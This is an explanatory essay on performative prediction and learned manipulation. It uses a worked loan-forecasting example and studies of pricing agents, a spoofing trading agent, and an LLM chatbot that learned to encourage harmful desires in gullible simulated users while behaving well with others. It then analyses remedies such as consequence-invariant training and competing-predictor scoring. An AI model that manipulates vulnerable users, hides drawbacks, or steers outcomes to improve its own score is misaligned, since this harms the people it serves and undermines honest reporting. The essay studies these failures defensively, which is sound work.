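In simulations, at least, we know what did the learning. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes a widely cited experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which pricing agents using Q-learning learned to collude in a simulated online market. Nobody programmed them to keep prices high, and they had no agreement to do so. Economists call collusion without an agreement *tacit collusion*.

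Each of these agents faced a rival that was also learning, so the rival's responses kept changing instead of following a fixed rule. The two sellers gained at the expense of buyers rather than each other. High prices alone don't prove that an agent learned how its rival responds, since some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated only because they confused the effects of successive moves. How serious a threat such collusion poses in real markets remains disputed.

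An agent that learns against a rule-based rival is closer to the loan predictor, and the results for such agents are mixed. Theory and simulations suggest that when two firms use pricing rules and one switches to a learning algorithm, both firms' prices rise or stay the same. The firm that keeps its rule can benefit more than the one that switches. But *The Illusion of Collusion* cites work from 2023 in which pricing agents could lose revenue when their competitors followed rules. A learner can therefore profit little even from a perfectly predictable responder.

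The clearest example of a program that learned to exploit other programs comes from a trading simulation. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) studies *spoofing*, which is illegal in the United States and means placing orders you intend to cancel, often to create a false impression of supply or demand. The simulated market had 1,000 traders that relied on their own valuations of a stock, and 10 fast ones that predicted short-term price movements from other traders' orders. Messages between these 10 and the exchange took less than half a millisecond.

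Byrd first programmed a trader to spoof and ran it with various settings over more than 1,000 simulated market days. The spoofer made money, and the 10 fast traders that read other participants' orders did worse. The remaining traders gained indirectly, presumably because the fast traders had been taking advantage of them. Spoofing was therefore profitable even though only about 1 percent of participants read others' orders.

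Byrd then replaced this trader with a learning agent that could place and cancel ordinary orders. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small amount for each request. Byrd did not instruct it to mislead anyone, but it learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy.

Spoofing is the market case most like a forecast that changes its own outcome. A spoofing order that never executes affects the price only through what other traders infer from it, just as a published forecast affects a loan only because the lender's software reads it. A purchase from Timber Hill, by contrast, was a real trade.

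The experiment shows that a learner can find such a strategy, but the setting made this fairly easy. Byrd had already confirmed that spoofing would be profitable, and the agent's short list of possible actions included everything it needed. The agent's training also counted future rewards, so a misleading order could get credit for a later profit. A myopic forecaster would miss that delayed benefit. The experiment didn't vary how regularly the other traders responded, so it can't show whether noisier traders would have been harder to exploit.

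### Readers who can be told apart

People respond less consistently than programs, but they aren't always harder to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they updated the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely, then collected ratings for the new version. Other language models played the users, so this is evidence about responders designed to behave like people, not about people themselves.

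In one set of conversations, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, and approved if it encouraged a harmful desire. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage such desires, even though it began with safety training that discouraged such replies and explored only through random variation in its own text.

Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user. Some had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were the first kind, the chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else.

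The loan example shows how much telling readers apart can reduce the data needed to detect a forecast's influence. Suppose 2 percent of lenders always call collateral when the forecast is 0.30 or more, and the rest ignore the forecast. The average risk is then 0.215 after a high forecast and 0.20 after a low one. An analyst who can't distinguish the lenders would need about 11,500 forecasts per group to detect the difference. If one of the predictor's inputs identifies the lenders who act, the analyst needs only about eight forecasts per group for those lenders. Because they are 2 percent of all lenders, collecting that many would take about 400 forecasts per group.

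Telling the lenders apart also changes whether steering pays.

| Forecasts published | Average expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.20 for every lender | 0.160 |
| 0.95 for every lender | 0.709 |
| 0.95 for lenders who act, 0.20 for the rest | 0.158 |

The average gain is tiny because only 2 percent of lenders act. But for each of those lenders, the gain is the full 0.1125 from the original example, and the other 98 percent no longer penalize steering.

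This works only if the predictor can see something that separates responsive readers from the others. The simulated users' descriptions strongly hinted at how easily each user could be influenced, because the researchers had asked a language model to imply it. Real people may give weaker hints. A loan officer who approves half of all collateral calls at random gives the predictor no sign of which calls she will approve, so her inconsistency still protects her, while the differences between the simulated users did not protect them.

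In another part of the study, the chatbot's influence on events affected its own reward. A simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the answer, and then rated the rest of the conversation based partly on how the experience had gone. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic because the harmful choice always led to a good experience. But the event does happen before the learner receives its score, as the loan example requires.

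### What a forecaster shares with these learners

The table includes only cases where it is reasonably clear what learned and how the responder behaved, so it leaves out the petrol stations.

| Learner | Responder | What the learner earned |
|---|---|---|
| Two day traders | Program with a fixed quoting rule | Trading profit |
| Amazon sellers and repricing companies | Mostly programs that undercut rivals | Sales profit |
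| Simulated pricing agents | Other learning agents | Sales profit |
| Simulated trading agent | Programmed traders | Trading profit |
| Chatbot | Language models playing users | Approval |

None of these cases combines a real automated consumer with a trained program that found the consumer's rule unaided. People worked out the rules in the cases outside simulations, and the programs that learned from results alone did so in simulated markets and conversations that researchers had designed.

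Profit also rewards influence more directly than accuracy does. The day traders could raise the price with one set of trades and profit from another, so it didn't matter that they made the first purchases at prices nobody else would have considered sensible. A forecaster must use the same number to influence the event and predict it. This is why the payment holiday was useless to the loan predictor when the trigger was 0.60.

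A forecaster that publishes several forecasts of the same event is less restricted. Suppose the loan predictor publishes one every day from Monday to Friday, and each is scored against Friday's payment. The lender grants the payment holiday as soon as a forecast reaches 0.60 and doesn't withdraw it. The holiday cuts the risk to 0.02. The predictor could publish 0.60 on Monday, for an expected loss of 0.356, and then 0.02 on the other four days, for a loss of 0.0196 each. The total is about 0.43, compared with 0.80 for publishing 0.20 every day. Like the day traders' first purchases, Monday's forecast incurs a loss that makes the later gains possible. Training would have to credit that forecast with the lower losses later in the week, though, because its own score is poor.

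Forecasters can act as often as the other learners, but they may not learn the results as quickly. A system that forecasts thousands of loans a day collects more outcomes than the two traders ever did. But the traders could see the program's new prices after each trade and adjust their next move, while a forecaster may wait days for an outcome. It also helps to deal with the same responder repeatedly. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* suggests that pricing algorithms could learn to collude even over short selling seasons if they remember earlier seasons against the same opponents. A forecaster whose automated readers change every month would have less chance to gain this experience.

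The largest difference is probably how freely the learner can vary its actions. A trader can buy a few shares to see what happens, and a seller can try a high price at night, but an ordinary predictor has no reason to publish 0.95 for a borrower whose records support 0.20. A language model that writes out its forecasts varies them more, and the chatbot's training shows that such variation can be enough for a learner to find replies its earlier training discouraged.

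A company could remove much of the remaining difference by trading on the forecasts it publishes and training its predictor on the profits. The predictor would then earn money by moving the price, as the day traders did, even if its forecasts were inaccurate.

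## What would make the influence harder to learn or not worth using?

Someone who wanted to protect the borrower in the loan example could change how the lender's software responds or how engineers train the predictor. Some changes remove the gain from steering, while others only make it harder to learn during training.

### Software that skips some calls

Suppose the software acts on only a fraction r of the forecasts at or above 0.30, chosen at random. As with the loan officer who approved only some calls, steering gains nothing once r falls to 0.8. The influence is still easy to detect at r = 0.8, where detection takes only about seven weeks per group by the two-group formula.

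Skipping fewer calls than it takes to eliminate the gain also helps, because a smaller gain is harder to confirm. At r = 0.9, steering lowers the loss by about 0.05. A procedure that only compares scores would need about 360 weeks per group to confirm the gain, compared with 60 when the software makes every call. Detecting the influence itself would take about five weeks per group.

How many calls the software has to skip depends on the borrower. If the undisturbed risk is b, steering pays only when it pushes the risk above 1 − b, where outcomes become more predictable than they were at b. This requires

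r > (1 − 2b)/(0.95 − b).

The limit is 0.94 for a borrower with a risk of 0.10, 0.80 at 0.20, and about 0.62 just below the trigger. To remove the gain for every borrower below the trigger, the software would have to skip about 38 percent of its calls, leaving that share of the loans the lender considers risky without security.

The predictor must also be unable to predict which calls the software will skip. If the software skips every fifth week and the predictor has the date as an input, the predictor can publish 0.95 in the other four weeks and keep the full gain in each.

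### Replacing the trigger with a ramp

The lender could instead make the software respond gradually. Suppose it never calls collateral at forecasts up to 0.25, always does so from 0.65, and in between calls with a probability that rises in a straight line. On this ramp, the risk is

R(p) = 0.20 + 1.875(p − 0.25).

| Published forecast | Risk with the trigger | Expected loss | Risk with the ramp | Expected loss |
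|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

The forecasts 0.20 and 0.95 are still self-consistent and have the same losses as before, so the ramp doesn't reduce the gain from steering. It also adds a self-consistent forecast near 0.31, which is unstable because the slope of 1.875 makes each refit nearly double the distance from it. Retraining from 0.32 reaches 0.95 in seven refits, while retraining from 0.30 falls to 0.20 in five.

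The ramp can make the influence easier to find when forecasts vary little. If they scatter around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, one passes 0.25 about every 160 weeks but almost never passes 0.30, so the records contain a faint trace of an effect that would almost never show up with the trigger. With a standard deviation of 0.05, forecasts pass 0.30 fairly often, and the trigger's large jump is easier to notice than the ramp's occasional calls.

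The ramp also lowers the barrier between the two stable forecasts. On the way from 0.20 to 0.95, the loss peaks at 0.26 instead of 0.47, so a search that tolerates a temporary increase is more likely to reach 0.95. But a search that accepts only reductions in loss has to start above 0.44 to get there with the ramp, whereas with the trigger it could start at 0.30.

### Varied lenders and slow ones

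Variety among lenders can have the same effect as a ramp. Suppose many lenders each follow a fixed rule, with triggers spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.65, and the predictor can't tell which one will read a forecast. The average response is then the one in the table.

Spreading out the lenders' triggers can be worse than giving them all the same one. If the triggers run from 0.10 to 0.90, an honest forecast of 0.20 sets off one lender in eight, which raises the average risk to 0.29. The next refit raises the forecast to 0.29, which sets off more lenders. No forecast below 0.95 is self-consistent, so retraining drives the forecast up to 0.95 from any starting point, even though nothing in the retraining rewards steering.

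Lenders that respond in opposite ways offer better protection. If half of them call collateral after a high forecast and the other half grant a payment holiday that cuts the risk to 0.02, the average risk is about 0.49. Whether the borrower pays is then almost as unpredictable as possible, so a high forecast is worth publishing only if the predictor's inputs reveal which kind of lender will respond.

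Delay prevents myopic updates from capturing the gain but doesn't remove it. If a collateral call affects next week's payment instead of this week's, a predictor that always publishes 0.95 still has an expected loss of 0.0475 in every week after the first. Selection over longer periods could capture this gain, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. If the delay varies and only half the calls take effect by Friday, the effect on that week's payment is the same as if half the calls were skipped.

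### Training that ignores consequences

The operator of a predictor often cannot control how consumers respond, but it does control the training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose *consequence-invariant training*, under which training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. The ban covers the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the predictor.

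In the loan example, this rules out on-policy reinforcement learning on published forecasts and any live trial that keeps whichever predictor scored better with its own customers. Engineers may still train the predictor on fixed records to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for those records and a chosen prior. They may even train it to answer questions about what its own forecasts would cause.

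The paper's approach to performative prediction builds on those answers. It treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, so the predictor can separately estimate the risk if someone publishes 0.20 and the risk if someone publishes 0.95. A separate program, the *scaffold*, then searches for a number that equals the risk that publishing it would produce. In the loan example, both 0.20 and 0.95 qualify, so the scaffold has to choose between them by an explicit, audited rule. A rule that prefers the lower predicted chance of harm, for example, would select 0.20. The predictor can therefore model its influence in full, while code that people can inspect determines whether to use that influence.

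If no number qualifies, the paper allows the scaffold to publish one that comes close. This works badly for the intensive care unit that gives extra care only when the forecast risk of death is over 70 percent. A forecast of 70 percent leads to a 90 percent chance of death, a gap of 20 percentage points, and every forecast that triggers the extra care has a gap of more than 50 points. The closest match is therefore 70 percent, which is also the best-scoring forecast and leaves the patients without the extra care.

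The proposed safety check probably wouldn't prevent this. It withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted chance of harm compared with publishing nothing. If the unit gives no extra care when it has no forecast, publishing nothing also leaves the patients with a 90 percent chance of death. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes withholding is the cautious option. A scaffold that ranked forecasts by predicted deaths would trigger the care, but only by publishing an inaccurate number.

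### What the proofs cover

The paper's formal definition of invariance uses swaps of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and make no difference to the prior. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, it gives each event the same probability as the event's swapped counterpart. The paper proves that the exact Bayesian answer has this property.

In one of its examples, a position on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. If the published forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the probability of a step to the right equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that favours steps to the right at +3 must favour steps to the left equally strongly at −3. It therefore can't pull the position toward +5 from both sides.

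The paper notes that this symmetry doesn't prevent a pull toward 0. The predictor can also still publish 3/4 everywhere to the right of 0 and 1/4 everywhere to the left, which lowers the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. The symmetry rules out a preference for one of two mirror-image futures, but it doesn't rule out a preference for predictable futures. Preventing that preference depends on the separate ban on rewarding consequences.

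The main theorem concerns trained predictors, which only approximate the Bayesian answer. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the safety check would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let S be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. At every stage of training,

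probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × S.

If S were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The proof only averages over the bands, so the result is reassuring only if both numbers are small. The paper assumes that C is finite and argues informally that it is small, because nothing in training favors the dangerous predictors. It argues that S is small because the harms it considers require many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor must misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 people. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence.

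Harming the borrower in the loan example takes no such coordination, because one forecast above 0.30 is enough and an untrained predictor could easily publish one. The sparsity argument is more relevant to harming thousands of borrowers whose lenders all respond differently. If the lenders share a trigger, a single systematic error, such as overestimating everyone's risk, could harm all of their borrowers. The paper also concedes that neither number can be calculated directly, and that tests could refute a claim that S is small but couldn't prove it.

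### The cost in fresh data

Under consequence-invariant training, outcomes that follow published forecasts can't influence the current training run, only a later one, where they are ordinary observations in a larger dataset. If the lender moves its trigger in March, a predictor trained in January won't reflect the change until engineers train again. Successive runs amount to periodic retraining, which doesn't reward steering but can still settle at 0.95. Engineers also lose a natural check on new versions, since they can't keep or reject them based on live accuracy.

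*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) earlier proposed forecasting for an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything else. In the hospital example, the predictor would publish 0.90, which triggers the care. Only 20 percent of the patients would then die, so a correct forecast for the imagined world would look badly wrong compared with the actual outcomes.

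An operator could collect data that the predictor can't influence by sometimes withholding the forecast. Suppose the lender sees no forecast in one randomly chosen week out of ten, and engineers train only on those weeks. The risk in those weeks is 0.20 whatever the predictor would have published, so engineers can train on recent outcomes without rewarding steering. However, they discard nine-tenths of the new data, and the lender has to manage without a forecast in the withheld weeks. A hospital could hardly do the same if withholding the forecast meant withholding care.

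### Predictors that compete

Hudson's joint scoring rule lets training use fresh outcomes but removes the reward for influencing them. Two or more predictors each forecast what would happen under every action the decision-maker might take. After the decision-maker acts, each predictor's score is its own accuracy for that action minus the average accuracy of the others. With two predictors and the Brier loss, the first predictor's expected loss relative to the second is

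(p₁ − R)² − (p₂ − R)²,

where R is the risk under the action taken. The term R(1 − R), through which steering pays, is the same for both predictors and cancels.

Suppose the lender wants to be paid on Friday and will call collateral only if that lowers the risk of a missed payment. Honest predictors would forecast a risk of 0.20 without a call and 0.95 with one, so the lender would not call. A single predictor, scored only on the action taken, could lower its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.0475 by claiming that the risk without a call is 0.99. The lender would then call collateral, and the predictor would be scored on its accurate forecast of 0.95.

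This lie is useless against an honest competitor. Under Hudson's decision rule, the lender believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so it would accept the competitor's 0.20 and make no call. The dishonest predictor's loss would then be 0.62 higher than its competitor's. Even if the lender did call collateral, both predictors would have forecast 0.95 and neither would score better.

In an equilibrium, no predictor can improve its expected score by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson's main theorem is that in every equilibrium under these rules, the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and every predictor honestly forecasts that action's outcomes. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can work for every possible set of preferences. Hudson concludes that such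 incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Real predictors would have different information and make different mistakes, and Hudson leaves that case to future work. The guarantee is also weaker for actions not taken. A predictor can't gain by lying about them, but it may not lose anything by telling a moderate lie.

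Forecasting each action separately is essential. If the loan software kept reading a single number from one of two competing predictors, competition would make steering more attractive. If the other predictor forecast 0.20, the first could publish 0.95 and trigger a collateral call that made its own forecast right and its competitor's wrong. Its relative gain would be 0.5625, five times the gain from steering without a competitor.

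The lender would therefore have to replace its trigger with a program that compares actions using stated preferences over their outcomes. The list of actions would also have to be detailed. If "call collateral" could mean a deposit of $500 or $5,000, a predictor might still influence the amount. Long lists needn't be a serious problem, because the number of comparisons in Hudson's search procedure grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so a list of 1,000 actions would take about ten comparisons.

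In Hudson's simulation, joint scoring also removed manipulation that a predictor had already learned. Training the predictor against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as removing the gradient path through the decision. A second version randomly switched off parts of the network to get two different forecasts from it, which reduced the manipulation faster and further. The results are encouraging, but the simulated world was very small.

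### Moving predictors between borrowers

Krueger and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates several learners through separate copies of the same environment. A learner that sacrifices accuracy now to make a later outcome more predictable has usually moved to another copy by the time that outcome occurs, so another learner gets the benefit. There should be more learners than steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

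The loan example shows when this should work. Suppose one predictor always publishes 0.95, another always publishes 0.20, and they exchange borrowers every week.

| When a call affects payment | Do the predictors swap? | Loss from publishing 0.95 | Loss from publishing 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same week | No | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| Same week | Yes | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| Next week | No | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
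| Next week | Yes | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Context swapping does not protect against the fast consumers that make influence easiest to learn. If the effect arrives in the same week, the predictor gets its score before it moves, so swapping makes no difference. Swapping matters when the effect arrives a week late, because each predictor then faces the risk the other one created, and selection favours the predictor that publishes 0.20.

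The protection against delayed effects also depends on how many predictors already steer. In a large group, if more than half publish 0.95, a predictor will usually inherit a borrower with a risk of 0.95. Publishing 0.95 then scores better, even with swapping.

In the unit tests by Krueger and colleagues, where the benefit arrived one round late, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a group of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping failed in the simulated news recommender, even though that experiment met the condition on group size, which is a good reason not to rely on the unit tests alone. Swapping also requires many similar environments, which are much easier to keep separate in a simulation than among real borrowers who may share a lender or an economy.

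### How an operator could measure the influence

An operator can check for influence before choosing a remedy. It should log each published forecast with the predictor's inputs and version, the time and the eventual outcome. If the operator can also see whether the software called collateral, it can learn the software's rule much faster than from payments alone. If the software is deterministic, one forecast on each side of the trigger is enough to show that it reacts.

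The easiest way to estimate the effect on payments is a regression discontinuity comparison at the trigger. It uses variation already in the records, so it gives the predictor nothing new to learn from, but it assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the trigger.

Randomising forecasts near the trigger avoids that assumption. Suppose 10 borrowers have an honest forecast of 0.29 and another 10 have one of 0.31, and the operator tosses a coin for each borrower to decide which of the two numbers to publish. About ten borrowers will get each number, which is enough to detect the jump in risk from roughly 0.30 to 0.95. Each published forecast differs from the honest one by at most 0.02, and the expected number of collateral calls doesn't change. But chance decides which borrowers face a call, and some who would otherwise have avoided one will miss a payment because of the call.

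Measuring the effect on a borrower with a risk of 0.20 does more harm, because the operator has to publish a number far from its real estimate. Eight weeks of publishing 0.95 would cause about six extra missed payments. If the operator publishes high forecasts only rarely, the harm is spread out but the measurement takes longer. At one high forecast per thousand borrower-weeks, collecting eight takes about 8,000 borrower-weeks. Hudson similarly argues that when decision-makers randomise their actions, less probable actions take more training data to learn about.

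Such an experiment can give the predictor the variation it lacked. If on-policy training scores each randomised forecast on the outcome that followed it, the predictor gets trials of 0.95 that it would never have made by itself. Periodic retraining can also go wrong, even though it doesn't compare the forecasts' scores. Suppose the operator publishes 0.95 in a share s of weeks and trains on all the payments without recording which weeks were part of the experiment. The borrower then appears to have a risk of 0.20 + 0.75s. Once s exceeds about 13 percent, this apparent risk reaches the trigger, and the next version of the predictor sets off the software by itself.

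The operator can avoid both problems by keeping the experimental weeks out of the training data. The operator also needs less evidence than a training procedure that relies on scores alone. But a large platform could collect enough evidence for either in a day, so the operator would have to separate the data before the experiment began.

Withholding forecasts in randomly chosen weeks also lets the operator test for steering without publishing false forecasts. If a predictor has settled at 0.95, the borrower misses 95 percent of payments when the lender sees the forecast and 20 percent when it doesn't. Withholding the forecast therefore raises the predictor's expected loss from 0.0475 to 0.72. The test detects only the influence of current forecasts, so a predictor that publishes 0.20 would show no difference.
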